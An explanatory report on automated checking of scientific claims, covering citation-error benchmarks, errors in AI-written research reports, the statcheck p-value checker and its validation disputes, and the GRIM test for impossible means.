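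Human checkers also make mistakes. Huang and colleagues asked PhD-level specialists to check claims from AI-written research reports in their own fields. Among these they hid claims with known answers, four out of five of which contained a planted error. The specialists judged 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly, so they must have misjudged at least 24% of the planted errors. Their accuracy rose to 90.9% over four rounds in which they instead settled disagreements between the existing verdict and an AI agent's new one, after seeing the reasons for the first and the evidence for the second. Checking these claims was harder than checking a citation, because the specialists had to compare each claim with the wider literature.

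### VeriCite

Most datasets record only whether a source supports a claim. VeriCite, which Liu and colleagues published in November 2026, also records the type of error. It has 1,453 citations, mainly from machine learning papers, each pairing a sentence with a passage from the cited paper. Of these, 504 are correct, and the other 949 fall into nine types of error. The table shows the range of F1 scores that eight models achieved on five of these types when they reasoned before answering.

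| Type | What is wrong | Citations | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence | The source has nothing that supports the claim | 431 | 0.92–0.99 |
| Numeric error | A key number is different | 85 | 0.73–0.87 |
| Over-generalization | The claim is broader than the finding | 74 | 0.28–0.53 |
| Over-specific | The claim is narrower than the finding | 61 | 0.17–0.52 |
| Partial evidence | The source supports only part of the claim | 25 | 0.19–0.43 |

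The models' macro-F1 across all ten labels, including "correct", averaged 53.5%. Qwen-3.5, a model with freely available weights, scored highest at 60.1%. When Liu and colleagues merged the nine error types into a single "incorrect" label, the average rose to 94.5%.

The 94.5% two-label score is doubtful because it doesn't fit the paper's other results. Merging the error types doesn't change the "correct" label, so its F1 should be the same in both versions. In the ten-label version it is between 0.78 and 0.86, which would make a two-label macro-F1 above 0.93 impossible. If the ten-label results are right, the two-label score is probably between 0.8 and 0.9. That would still be far above 53.5%, but a checker based on these models would make many more wrong decisions than a score of 94.5% implies.

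The score for naming errors is low partly because macro-F1 gives each label equal weight, including "other", which has only 18 citations and almost no model identified correctly. The models chose the right label for 76% of the citations. People also find the types hard to separate. Two annotators who labelled the same distorted citations reached a kappa of 0.76 on one small sample and 0.63 on another.

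The scores have some of the same limits as SciClaimEval's. The models receive the right evidence, and people made most of the errors deliberately. Wrong claims are also far too common. About 65% of VeriCite's citations are wrong, compared with perhaps 17% in medical articles.

### When 278 becomes 300

In one VeriCite example, a sentence states that a new dataset has 300 more annotations than the previous one. The source passage gives 1,593 annotations for the new dataset and 1,315 for the old one. Claude Sonnet 5.5 subtracted the two numbers, got 278, called 300 "a reasonable approximation" and labelled the citation correct. The annotators had labelled it a numeric error.

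Liu and colleagues conclude that the model had the right number and still accepted the wrong one because it applied too loose a standard. But their prompt defines a numeric error only as altering a key numerical value, and it doesn't say how much a writer may round. The model had to set its own tolerance, and the one it used is defensible. The printed "300" doesn't show how precise it is. It could stand for anything from 250 to 350 if the writer rounded to the nearest hundred, but only 295 to 305 if they rounded to the nearest ten, which excludes 278. Rounding the two totals to 1,600 and 1,300 before subtracting also gives 300, which may be how such a figure would arise in practice.

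Whether 300 is acceptable depends on how the sentence uses the number. It is fine in a passing remark that the new dataset is somewhat larger, since the true increase is 21% and the rounded figure implies 23%, and writing "about 300" would remove any objection. But a rounded number is wrong if the reader will calculate with it, as with a dose or the number of patients in a meta-analysis, or if the rounding changes a comparison. For example, if a rival dataset added 290 annotations, "300" would wrongly put the new dataset ahead. Thresholds cause the same problem, because a p-value of 0.052 rounds to 0.05 but is above 0.05.

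A checker can apply part of this as a rule. It can accept a round number if the exact value rounds to it and the sentence has a word such as "about" or "roughly". For a number such as 302, it can require the exact value to fall within the ordinary rounding interval. Round numbers without such a word will still be ambiguous, so the checker should print the exact value beside its verdict. The model had calculated 278 but reported only "correct", and a reader who saw the 278 could have quickly decided whether it mattered.

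### Numbers in generated reports

Deep research systems make citation checks more urgent because they write long reports that few readers will check by hand. *DataSTORM* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes reports from a large database as well as the web. It answers questions by running database queries, and a language model then checks each drafted section against its sources. One of the researchers examined 50 numerical claims from 18 reports about armed conflicts. Of these claims, 86% matched the query's result, 10% didn't, and 4% were unclear. With only 50 claims, the true match rate could plausibly be anywhere from 74% to 93%.

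The same researcher judged that 94% of the queries had fetched the right data and found none that were clearly wrong. So the five bad numbers probably arose when the system turned correct results into sentences, even though it had already checked the draft.

Even when each number in a report matches its query, comparing the numbers can mislead readers if the queries measure different things. The DataSTORM team found that without a step to align the queries, one might count events while another added up deaths to describe the same scale of violence. Some queries for the same regional claim covered only Sudan, while others were not limited to it.

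Hirsch and colleagues traced where errors enter a report. In Nvidia's AI-Q, agents that copied passages from single documents made mistakes in 3.8% of the sampled outputs. Agents that summarised all the results of a search made mistakes in 62% of sentences, and agents that wrote research notes made them in 71%. But 84.7% of the errors in the finished reports came from the agent that assembled them. About 31% of that agent's errors were hallucinations, and the rest were faulty or missing citations. This suggests checking the final text against the original sources rather than the agents' notes.

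### The right number without its conditions

The simplest automatic check on a report looks for each number in the sources cited nearby. *Nomad* (2026) does this, accepting a number if it appears in a source exactly or in another format. Like the source check in MetaRigor, this method catches invented numbers but accepts a real number even when the sentence attaches it to the wrong thing.

Zhu and colleagues measured how often this happens. In one example, they asked how many shares of the games company Take-Two the investment group Point72 held at the end of 2022. GPT-6 Astra answered 256, which appears in the filings but is the holding of one firm in the group. The whole group held 2,854,645 shares. To distinguish such errors from miscopied numbers, the researchers judged separately whether each number matched its source and whether it referred to what the claim said. They compared the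 entity, concept, period, unit and scope, much as a check on a trial compares the group, outcome and time point.

| Agent | Claims scored | Number matches its source | Refers to the right thing | Right number, wrong meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1,454 | 99.0% | 93.8% | 6.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,347 | 98.8% | 94.7% | 5.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1,568 | 95.2% | 84.6% | 14.9% |

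In 68% to 82% of each agent's failing claims, the number was right but its meaning was wrong. Some of these were correct calculations from the wrong inputs rather than mislabelled figures, and excluding them leaves 54% to 72%. The questions were hardest when the right answer depended on a reporting rule that isn't printed beside the number. On questions about a group's total holdings, about 91% of claims matched a number in the source, but fewer than half referred to the right thing.

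The automatic scorer made mistakes too. Before debugging, it gave Claude 70.8% for referring to the right thing, and the final version gave the same answers 93.8%. A financial analyst who reviewed a sample of claims from all three agents put the overall rate at 88.0%, against the scorer's 90.6%, so the final figures are roughly right. They come from financial filings, and nobody has shown that the rates are the same for citations of scientific papers.

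The same kind of error occurs in scientific writing. Wu and colleagues describe a report on removing alcohol from wine that gave temperatures for a spinning cone column but cited a study of a different machine, which ran under different conditions. Liu and colleagues give an example from a published study that described its three focus groups as "a number recommended" by earlier studies. The cited study had only counted how many groups other researchers used, and found anything from 1 to 96. The team that did the count later examined 205 articles citing their study and found that about half had mistaken its description for a recommendation.

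Missing conditions are harder to judge than wrong ones, because every sentence leaves something out. One workable rule is to check whether the paper reports the same outcome under other conditions. If the trial had tested two doses, and relapses fell by 30% with the higher dose and by 5% with the lower one, "the drug cut relapses by 30%" would be true only of the higher dose. The checker should return "partly supported" and name the dose. If both doses had cut relapses by about 30%, leaving out the dose would not mislead readers.

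This rule can't help when the paper reports only one set of conditions. A trial that enrolled only adults with severe illness has no result for mild cases, so nothing in it conflicts with a sentence about "patients". Nor does the paper conflict with a sentence that reports a 30% reduction but omits that the risk started at 0.50%. In such cases, the most useful output is the verdict and the conditions that the sentence left out, including the risk without treatment. Papers that agents write about their own experiments have the same problem. *ScientistCrew* (2026) reports that people who checked 618 numbers in five such papers found one wrong, while the errors that survived were mostly claims stated too broadly.

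## Whether a paper's statistics agree with one another

A sentence can match the paper it cites and still repeat a number that is inconsistent with the paper's other numbers. In the invented trial, the relapse counts are inconsistent with the printed p-value of 0.048 unless the test was one-sided. A checker can detect this from the paper alone.

A paper's numbers are consistent if some set of exact values fits the calculation the paper describes and rounds to the numbers reported. Consistent numbers may still be impossible to get from any real data. The GRIM test checks for this in means.

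Many numbers in a paper constrain each other. Percentages must match the counts, subgroups must add up to the total, and a ratio must lie inside its confidence interval. Most of the research has concerned p-values, because psychologists report them in a fixed format together with the numbers needed to recompute them.

### How statcheck recomputes a p-value

Sacha Epskamp and Michèle Nuijten began statcheck, a program in the R language, after colleagues had checked more than a thousand p-values by hand. Nuijten and colleagues describe four steps:

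1. The program converts a PDF or HTML file to plain text. HTML converts cleanly, but some publishers' PDFs contain pictures of signs such as "<" and "=", and the conversion loses them.
2. It searches the text for results in the format that the American Psychological Association (APA) prescribes, such as "t(30) = 1.96, p = .059". It recognises t, F, chi-square and z tests and correlations, and later versions also read Q, a test used in meta-analysis.
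3. It recomputes the p-value from the test statistic and the degrees of freedom. By default it assumes a two-sided test.
4. It compares the two p-values, allowing for rounding. It marks a mismatch as an inconsistency. If one p-value is significant at 0.05 and the other is not, it marks a decision error, which Nuijten and colleagues call a gross inconsistency.

The t-test in the second step could come from two groups of 16 people, since such a test has 16 + 16 − 2 = 30 degrees of freedom. The two-sided p-value for a t of exactly 1.96 is 0.0593. But the printed 1.96 may stand for anything from 1.955 to 1.965. Pleunes (2025), in *Using AI-Powered Data Extraction to Improve Reproducibility in Scientific Literature*, a bachelor's thesis, gives the p-values at those limits as 0.05996 and 0.05873. Any printed p-value that rounds from somewhere in this range is consistent:

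| Printed after "t(30) = 1.96" | Verdict |
|---|---|
| p = .059 | Consistent |
| p = .06 | Consistent |
| p = .058 | Inconsistency |
| p = .05 | Decision error |
| p < .05 | Decision error |

Whether "p = .05" counts as significant depends on convention, because 0.05 is exactly the threshold. Statcheck counts it as significant by default, because Nuijten and colleagues found that authors had done so for 94.3% of 236 results reported this way. It also counts "p = .000" as an error by default, because a p-value is never exactly zero. Users can change both settings, according to the software's manual (Nuijten, in *Extract Statistics from Articles and Recompute P-Values*).

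The program recomputes the p-value from the test statistic and degrees of freedom, but any of the three may be wrong. Nuijten and colleagues give the example "F(2, 56) = 1.203, p < .001". The recomputed p-value is 0.31, which looks like a serious error. But if the decimal point was misplaced and F should have been 12.03, the reported p-value was correct.

### The drug trial, tested again

statcheck would not read the invented trial's result, because it is in a table and has no test statistic. Suppose the authors had also written "z = 1.66, p = .048" in the text. The exact z could be anything from 1.655 to 1.665, so the two-sided p-value is between 0.096 and 0.098. The printed value is about half that, and it falls on the other side of 0.05. The program would mark a decision error.

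A one-sided test gives a p-value between 0.048 and 0.049, so the printed value is right if the authors ran one. statcheck has an option that searches the whole article for "one-tailed", "one-sided" or "directional". If it finds any of them, it accepts results that would be consistent as one-sided tests, even if the word refers to a different analysis. If the trial's authors had written "we ran no one-sided tests", the program would accept 0.048 because the sentence contains "one-sided", even though the sentence means the value is wrong. With the option off, statcheck marks correctly reported one-sided tests as errors.

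A checker that works from the counts in the table has to choose a formula as well as a direction. These are the p-values for 21 relapses in 60 patients against 30 in 60:

| Test | One-sided | Two-sided |
|---|---|---|
| z-test | 0.048 | 0.097 |
| z-test with continuity correction | 0.070 | 0.14 |
| Fisher's exact test | 0.070 | 0.14 |

Only the one-sided z-test without a correction gives 0.048. A match to three decimals is unlikely to be luck, so the checker can reasonably infer that the authors ran this test. To tell whether they meant to run it and told their readers, it has to find the sentence in the methods section about the direction of the tests. If the paper describes this test as one-sided, the numbers are consistent. If it describes all tests as two-sided, the p-value is a decision error. If it doesn't specify, it is most useful to report both p-values and note that the printed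 one fits only the one-sided test.

### Ratios and confidence intervals

Medical papers seldom print a test statistic. They usually give a ratio with a 95% confidence interval, and a program can recover the p-value from those. The calculation uses logarithms because the uncertainty of a ratio is roughly symmetric on the log scale. For a ratio R with limits L and U,

SE = (ln U − ln L) / (2 × 1.96)

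z = ln R / SE

and the p-value follows from z as before.

For the invented trial, the standard formula gives a risk ratio of 0.70 with an interval from 0.46 to 1.07. The standard error is then (0.068 + 0.777)/3.92 = 0.215, z is −0.357/0.215 = −1.66, and the two-sided p-value is 0.098. Rounding matters more here than it did for the t-test, because all three inputs are rounded. The p-value could be anywhere from 0.085 to 0.111 given the rounding, so 0.048 still cannot be the two-sided value.

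The problem is also visible without calculation, because a 95% interval that includes 1 should go with a two-sided p-value above 0.05. *Statistical significance and publication reporting bias in abstracts of reproductive medicine studies* used this rule to judge significance from the intervals in abstracts, checking whether they included 1 for ratios or 0 for differences between means.

The full calculation is of little use for very precise results. If a large study reports a ratio of 0.98 with an interval from 0.97 to 0.99, rounding allows a p-value anywhere from about 0.05 to far below 0.001, so almost any printed value would pass. The method also assumes a 95% interval, for which the divisor is 3.92. Some trials that test whether a new drug is no worse than an old one report a 90% interval, for which the divisor is 3.29. A program that uses 3.92 for these trials will compute a p-value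 that is too small.

Researchers have collected and used confidence intervals mostly for purposes other than catching errors. *Believability of relative risks and odds ratios in abstracts* used the log-scale conversion to fill in missing p-values. *Examination of CIs in health and medical journals from 1976 to 2019* used a text-mining method by Georgescu and Wren to collect ratios and their intervals from Medline, a database of medical papers, with more than 968,000 intervals from abstracts and 350,000 from full texts. Before the analysis, the researchers removed ratios that fell outside their own intervals, which affected 0.7% of the abstract intervals and 0.9% of the full-text ones. Each of these cases must contain at least one wrong number, unless the software misread the text. This test catches only the crudest mistakes, so the share of inconsistent ratios is probably higher.

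### How often papers fail the check

Nuijten and colleagues ran statcheck on 30,717 articles that eight psychology journals published between 1985 and 2013. It found readable results in 16,695 of them. Etemady and Roettger (2025), in *Statistical reporting inconsistencies in experimental linguistics*, repeated the exercise on 13,065 articles from 13 journals that publish experiments on language, including the main psycholinguistics journals, from 2000 to 2023. The results are strikingly similar:

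| | Nuijten and colleagues | Etemady and Roettger |
|---|---|---|
| Articles with readable results | 16,695 | 6,268 |
| p-values | 258,105 | 82,991 |
| Inconsistent p-values | 9.7% | 12.6% |
| Decision errors | 1.4% | 1.5% |
| Articles with an inconsistency | 49.6% | 49% |
| Articles with a decision error | 12.9% | 12% |

The share of articles with an inconsistency depends heavily on how many tests each article contains. In the psychology study, the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* had the highest share, 57.6%, because its articles contained more tests. Only 9.0% of the p-values in its average article were inconsistent, one of the lowest rates. Neither study found that errors had become more common over time.

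The first figure in the table probably overstates the problem. Nuijten and colleagues compared statcheck with an earlier hand count in 49 articles. People had found 4.3% of p-values inconsistent, while statcheck marked 7.2% of those it could read. Most of the gap came from 11 results printed as "p = .000", which the human coders had accepted, and 11 results that authors had corrected for violated assumptions or multiple tests. The two counts of decision errors were much closer, at 0.9% and 1.0%. The finding that one article in eight has a decision error is therefore more reliable than the finding that half have an inconsistency.

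Most of the mismatches are also small. The psychologist Daniël Lakens reanalysed the quarter of a million p-values and attributed most of the deviations to copying errors, p-values reported as "p = .000", "<" written in place of "=", and results that the program had misread.

Decision errors more often make a result look significant than nonsignificant. In the psychology study, 1.56% of the p-values reported as significant were decision errors, compared with 0.97% of those reported as nonsignificant. Authors reported 76.6% of results as significant, and the recomputed share was 74.4%. In the linguistics journals, 68% of the decision errors made a nonsignificant result look significant. Some of these could be one-sided tests that the authors didn't label. Authors may also check a disappointing result more carefully than a welcome one, or round 0.054 down to 0.05.

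Etemady and Roettger examined whether the decision errors affected what the papers concluded. In each of 164 articles with at least one decision error, they read the sentence around one of the errors. The meaning was clear in 155 of them, and in 132 of those (85%) the text interpreted the result according to the printed p-value. In the other 23 it followed the recomputed value, so the printed one was probably a typing error. Etemady and Roettger treat all 132 as true decision errors, which goes too far, because an author who ran a one-sided test and forgot to mention it would also follow the printed p-value. The 85% is better read as an upper limit on the share of decision errors that affected a conclusion.

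A single article can produce many errors from one cause. *Statistical reporting inconsistencies in experimental philosophy* found 15 inconsistent chi-square tests in one paper. One was "χ²(120) = 9.8, p = .002", which has a recomputed p-value of 1. The researchers suspected that the degrees of freedom were wrong and left the paper out of their totals. Their suspicion was probably correct, because a chi-square of 9.8 with one degree of freedom gives the printed p-value. The 120 may have been the number of participants. Among the remaining 173 articles, 38.7% had an inconsistency.

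### Journals that adopted the tool

Authors can fix most of these errors in minutes if someone points them out before publication. PsychOpen, a European open-access publisher of psychology journals, runs statcheck on articles before publishing them and asks authors to correct every inconsistency.

*Implementing statcheck during peer review is related to a steep decline* (2024) tested whether such a policy works, using more than 7,000 articles and 147,000 test results from before and after the change. It compared two journals that had added statcheck to peer review, *Psychological Science* and the *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology*, with two similar journals that had not, the *Journal of Experimental Psychology: General* and the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*. Inconsistencies and decision errors both fell considerably more steeply in the journals with statcheck. The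 researchers preregistered their analysis, which makes it less likely that they chose the comparison to fit the result.

The comparison journals help rule out a general improvement in psychology as the explanation, but they can't rule out other changes at the two journals that adopted statcheck. Editors who choose to adopt it may tighten other rules too. *Psychological Science* had also begun to award badges to papers with public data, which may have made authors more careful. With only two journals on each side, it is hard to separate the effect of statcheck from that of such policies.

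The researchers also measured the outcome with statcheck itself, so inconsistencies could have fallen partly because some authors rewrote a result in a format that the program doesn't read, or changed a correct p-value to pass the check. Most of the fall probably came from authors correcting their numbers, since that is the easiest response to a typing error. The study is good evidence that journals can remove the errors statcheck finds, but it provides no evidence about errors in tables or other formats.

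### Missed results and false alarms

The sharpest criticism of statcheck is that it fails to detect some reported results. Böschen (2024), in *statcheck is flawed by design and no valid spell checker*, tested it on 187 short strings with made-up results. It missed a t-test written with a semicolon instead of a comma, square brackets instead of round ones, or two spaces after the comma. It also missed results with an effect size between the test statistic and the p-value, as in "t(12) = 1.2, d = 3.4, p = .56". This last problem is likely to become more common, because journals increasingly ask for effect sizes.

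Böschen also found that the program misread other statistics as chi-square. He gave it 52 results, each labelled with a different upper- or lower-case letter, such as "A(12) = .3, p < .05". It read 46 and treated 43 of those as chi-square tests. The program accepts almost anything in place of the Greek letter χ because χ often disappears when software converts a PDF to text. As a result, it wrongly reports a decision error for a test of model fit printed as "R²(12) = .3, p < .05".

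Böschen concludes that nobody should use statcheck to look for errors. His strings show that these failures can happen but not how often, because nobody writes "A(12) = .3" in a paper. In the hand-checked set of 1,120 results from real articles, statcheck read 685, or 61%. An earlier version missed 201 results because they had an effect size in the middle and 150 because they were in tables. Statcheck reads much less outside journals that require APA format. It found results in only 24% of the articles that Nuijten and colleagues took from the *Public Library of Science* journals, although some of the rest may not have contained any tests.

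Nuijten replied to Böschen in 2025 under the title "Statcheck does what it is designed to do". She accepts that the program misses some results, as Springer Nature Communities' *Statistical Errors in Primary Studies* notes. The two positions are compatible because the program was built for one format, and a user who knows this can treat it as a partial check. But to a hurried author, a report with no errors looks the same whether the program read 50 results or two. Printing the number of results it read beside the number the paper contains would mostly solve this problem.

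False alarms are the other main objection. Statcheck's developers scanned thousands of papers and posted the results on PubPeer, a website for comments on published research. Schmidt (2016), in *Sources of false positives and false negatives in the STATCHECK algorithm*, discussed the report on one of his own papers. It listed 18 errors among 86 results, but 14 of the 18 were false alarms.

Most of the false alarms came from a standard correction. When researchers measure the same people several times, they often multiply the degrees of freedom of an F-test by a factor between 0 and 1, called epsilon, to allow for a violated assumption. This raises the p-value but leaves F unchanged. Authors customarily print the original degrees of freedom with the corrected p-value. Schmidt's paper had "F(3, 21) = 3.37, p = .053", and statcheck recomputed 0.038 and reported a possible decision error, although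 the printed value was right. In the same report, statcheck flagged a real mistake, "F(1, 7) = 3.74, p = .035", for which the recomputed value is 0.094.

Correcting for several tests can also make a reported p-value disagree with its test statistic. Someone who runs three tests may multiply each p-value by three, so that 0.01 becomes 0.03 while the test statistic stays the same. Schmidt points out that the program therefore tends to flag papers that include the necessary corrections and pass papers that omit them.

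How much this matters depends on how common corrections are. Nuijten and colleagues found the word "Bonferroni", the best-known correction for running several tests, in only 0.3% of their articles. Schmidt doubted their count, having found it in 7.6% of about 800 papers on his own computer. Statcheck's developers examined articles that used any of five kinds of correction, and attributed 97 of the 798 inconsistencies, or 12%, to the correction. The share was 33% for one of the corrections that use epsilon and zero for two others. Corrections therefore explain a minority of the errors that statcheck reports, but nearly all of them in some papers.

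### What the validation measured

In October 2016 the board of the German Psychological Society objected to the PubPeer postings, partly because nobody knew how accurate statcheck was. The developers answered in a *Response to Statement by the Executive Board of the German Psychological Society* (2016), and the next year they published *The validity of the tool "statcheck" in discovering statistical reporting inconsistencies*. They compared statcheck's classifications of the 685 results it could read with those of human coders. Statcheck's accuracy was between 96.2% and 99.9%, a range its website still gives.

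Accuracy is a flattering measure when errors are rare. The human coders found 34 inconsistencies among the 685 results, so a program that reported no errors at all would have been 95% accurate. Precision is more informative for someone who has just received a list of errors:

| One-sided search | "p = .000" and corrected p-values with original degrees of freedom | Errors reported | Correct | Precision |
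|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Not errors | 60 | 34 | 57% |
| On | Not errors | 48 | 29 | 60% |
| Off | Errors | 60 | 52 | 87% |
| On | Errors | 48 | 47 | 98% |

The difference between 60% and 98% comes from 18 results. Seven were printed as "p = .000", and 11 gave an epsilon-corrected p-value with the original degrees of freedom. Both sides have a fair case on those 11. The developers call them inconsistent because a reader can't get from the other printed numbers to the printed p-value, while Schmidt calls them correct because the p-values are right and the format is customary. If papers also printed epsilon, a program could correct the degrees of freedom, which would resolve this dispute.

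Schmidt used the same data to calculate that statcheck finds only 52% of inconsistencies. With the one-sided search on, it found 29 and missed an estimated 27. Five of the 27 were in results that it read but did not flag, and the other 22 were among the 435 results that it did not read. The developers' recall figures, which are between 85% and 100%, cover only the results that the program reads. Schmidt's figure is the recall an author can expect when running it on a whole paper, so it is the better guide for most users.

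Low recall and false alarms both cause trouble when researchers use the tool to select studies. At a three-day workshop, a group writing for Springer Nature Communities tried this on a meta-analysis of eight studies of whether people with depleted self-control behave less ethically. Statcheck found inconsistencies in three of the studies, and a fourth failed GRIM. Removing the four raised the pooled effect from 0.22 to 0.55, mostly because three of them had found effects in the opposite direction. The group didn't claim that the higher figure was more accurate. It gave up its plan to do the same for many meta-analyses, partly because statcheck's report doesn't show which study in a paper an error belongs to.

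### Language models that read, code that calculates

The weak step in these checks is reading the reported result. Böschen's own tool, which he tested in *Evaluation of JATSdecoder as an automated text extraction tool for statistical results* (2021), uses broader search rules. It accepts semicolons, effect sizes and degrees of freedom outside brackets, and it nearly reproduced the hand count of significant results in 49 articles. It doesn't decide whether a mismatch is an error, because the cause may be a one-sided test or a rounded number. It also leaves out tables, which his later program, tableParser, handles.

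Pleunes instead used a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to extract the statistics. A script splits the article into slightly overlapping pieces of 500 words, and the model fills in a fixed list of fields for each test: its type, degrees of freedom, test statistic, p-value, the sign in front of the p-value, epsilon and whether the test is one-sided. Python code then recomputes the p-value and compares it with the reported one. The script ran three times on each article, kept the most frequent answer, and cost about two cents per article.

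On 40 of the articles from statcheck's validation, the script found 805 of 869 results, or 93%. Of the 64 it missed, 45 had no printed p-value to check. After removing these and a few other unsuitable entries, Pleunes gives a detection rate of 98.4%. This figure isn't comparable with statcheck's 61%, because the thesis leaves out eight articles with results in tables that the script couldn't read. If every result in those articles is counted as missed, the script found 805 of 1,120, or 72%, which is still clearly better than statcheck.

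The script reported 64 inconsistencies, and the human coders agreed with 53 of them, a precision of 83%. Counting "p = .000" as an error raises the precision to 94%. Of the four remaining false alarms, three arose because the model copied ">" where the paper had "<", and one because it mistook a one-sided test for a two-sided one. The script failed to report only one inconsistency that it had read, because the code stored "4.00" as 4.0, which made the rounding interval ten times too wide.

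These are good results for a small model that is now old, and current models would probably copy the signs more reliably. But few of the results had epsilon corrections, so the test shows little about whether the script handles them. Pleunes also notes that a wrong guess about the direction of a test goes unnoticed whenever the printed p-value fits both. In the invented trial, if the paper doesn't mention the direction and the model guesses "one-sided", the code won't flag 0.048. A safer design has the model copy the sentence it based its answer on, and has the code compute both p-values when there is no such sentence.

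Once a model can read numbers in any format, code can check more than p-values. Pleunes recalculated the percentages in statcheck's own validation study and found one that didn't match the counts beside it. The study reported 632 correct acceptances, five false alarms and a specificity (the share of consistent results that the program accepted) of 99.8%, but 632 out of 637 is 99.2%. The developers confirmed the misprint and corrected it. statcheck could not have caught it, because the numbers were in a table and had no p-value.

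## Whether a reported number is possible

*The GRIM test* (Brown and Heathers, 2016), where GRIM stands for "granularity-related inconsistency of means", gives an invented example of a psychology paper that reports an impossible mean. In the experiment, 28 students drink water with cherry Kool-Aid and 27 drink plain water, then all rate from 1 to 7 how strongly they believe that pigs can fly. The invented paper reports a mean of 5.19 and a standard deviation of 1.34 for the Kool-Aid drinkers, 3.87 and 1.41 for the others, and t(53) = 3.56, p < .001. The p-value fits the t, so statcheck would accept it, and the t fits the means and standard deviations, but 28 whole-number ratings can't have a mean of 5.19.

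A reported number is possible if at least one data set of the stated kind and size gives that number after rounding. In the example, the data set is 28 whole numbers from 1 to 7. A consistency check can't detect an impossible mean, because the formula for t works with any mean.

A possible number is more or less plausible depending on how likely it would be if the researchers had run the study as they described. A fair coin can land heads 40 times in a row, so a report that it did is possible but very hard to believe. An impossible number means that either the paper's authors or the person checking it made a mistake, whereas an improbable one may be due to chance.

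### Means of whole numbers

The total of N whole numbers is a whole number S, so their mean must be S/N. For a mean M printed with D decimals, multiplying the ends of the rounding interval by N gives the range in which S must lie:

N × (M − 0.5 × 10^−D) to N × (M + 0.5 × 10^−D)

A reported mean of whole-number scores is impossible if no whole-number total produces it after rounding. For the 28 Kool-Aid drinkers, the reported mean of 5.19 requires a total between 145.18 and 145.46. A total of 145 would give a mean of 5.18, and 146 would give 5.21. The mean of 3.87 for the 27 plain-water drinkers is also impossible, because totals of 104 and 105 give 3.85 and 3.89.

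The test also works on percentages, since a percentage is a mean of zeros and ones. For example, a paper can't correctly report that 34% of 60 patients relapsed, because 20 patients would be 33% and 21 would be 35%. The test can rule out many more values when percentages are given to one decimal place. For 847 people, "29.1%" is impossible, because 246 people are 29.0% and 247 are 29.2%. A program can apply this test to a sentence written by a language model before finding the cited paper, as long as the sentence gives the number of people.

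The test gets weaker as the group grows. The mean of 28 whole numbers can have only 28 different fractional parts, from 0/28 to 27/28, but two printed decimals allow 100 endings. So 72 of the 100 endings are impossible. With 100 people, every two-decimal ending is possible and the test can't fail. In general, the share of random wrong means that it detects is

1 − N/10^D

or zero once N reaches 10^D.

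| People in the group | One decimal | Two decimals, or a whole percentage | Three decimals, or a percentage with one decimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 95% | 99.5% |
| 28 | 0% | 72% | 97% |
| 60 | 0% | 40% | 94% |
| 99 | 0% | 1% | 90% |
| 500 | 0% | 0% | 50% |

Checking several means is a stronger test than checking one. If a paper reports six mistyped means for groups of 75, each has a 75% chance of passing, but the chance that all six pass is 18%.

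Researchers often average several ratings per person, which makes the possible means more closely spaced. If each of N people answers L questions with whole numbers, the mean is a whole number divided by N × L. Brown and Heathers give the example of 21 people who rate how rich, famous and successful they feel, with a reported average of 3.77. This is impossible because the closest totals for the 63 ratings, 237 and 238, give means of 3.76 and 3.78. With 25 people and five questions, N × L is 125, and every mean with two decimals is possible, so the test can't detect an error. If the paper averages each person's total instead of their mean rating, the number of questions doesn't matter, because the divisor is N.

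### What the first 71 articles showed

Brown and Heathers tried the test on 260 articles published from 2011 to 2015 in three leading psychology journals. All contained the word "Likert", the name for this kind of rating scale. Most had no suitable data or had groups too large for the test, which left 71. In 35 of these, every mean they could test was possible. The other 36 had at least one impossible mean or percentage, and 16 of them had many, in some cases more than half of the numbers the test could check.

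They then requested the data behind the 21 articles with the more serious problems. They received data for eight, and an author of a ninth checked the numbers and confirmed the problem. All nine articles contained reporting errors. The most common cause was a wrong sample size. The researchers had left out some participants, or some participants had skipped a question, but the paper gave the size of the full group. The means were correct in these cases. In one article, a spreadsheet formula selected the wrong cells and treated one group's mean and standard deviation as two more scores in the other group. In another, an author had copied numbers from the wrong part of the software's output.

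The nine confirmations out of nine are a good result, but they come only from articles that had the most obvious problems and whose authors were willing to cooperate. The other 12 never provided anything usable. The study also doesn't show how often a single impossible mean in an otherwise clean paper is a false alarm. Even in the articles with confirmed errors, the researchers had raised at least one false alarm by mistaking an average of several ratings for a single rating.

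The test could examine only articles with small groups, so the figure of 36 in 71 isn't an error rate for psychology. The test also misses many wrong means, so some of the 35 articles that passed probably contained errors too.

A failed test doesn't show what went wrong, but other statistics in the paper can help. Suppose two groups of 44 have means of 5.36 and 4.77, with t(86) = 2.31, but the author mistypes 5.36 as 5.63. The mistyped mean is impossible for 44 people, and recomputing t from it gives 3.36. The mismatch suggests a typing error, because the software calculated the printed t from the correct mean. In the Kool-Aid example, the impossible means give exactly the printed t, so somebody must have calculated t from them. In the story behind it, the researchers had added 0.40 to one mean and subtracted it from the other, which turned a p-value of .17 into one below .001. The "true"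 plain-water mean in the 2016 version of the story, 4.27, is also impossible for 27 people.

### False alarms from GRIM

The arithmetic is simple, and most false alarms come from misunderstanding the data. A July 2026 commentary, *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience*, describes how people commenting on published papers have misused the test.

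It is easy to misapply the test to ages. It works if researchers recorded age in completed years, but if they calculated it from dates of birth, the ages have decimals and almost any mean is possible. Almost any mean is also possible for pain marked on a continuous line, time measurements, and scores that researchers have weighted or rescaled.

Composite scores caused a dispute over experiments on whether men can smell women's sexual arousal. A critic judged several reported means impossible, assuming that each man had given one rating per smell. The original authors replied that each score was the average of two or three ratings, such as pleasantness and sexiness, which made some of these means possible. The guide to scrutiny, an R package that runs these tests, has a similar example. Three of six means from 40 people fail if the user treats a three-question scale as a single question, but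 all six pass if the user enters the correct number of questions.

Some papers give only a total sample size. The same guide describes a study of 40 people in two groups with means of 5.3 and 4.71. If each group had 20 people, a mean of 4.71 would be impossible. But if the groups had 23 and 17 people, both means are possible, and two other uneven splits also work. A checker that assumes equal groups would report an error that may not exist.

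It can also be unclear how many decimals a mean was rounded to. For 16 people, a mean of 3.4 is possible if it was rounded to one decimal, because 54/16 is 3.375, but impossible if software shortened it from 3.40. A checker should report both results.

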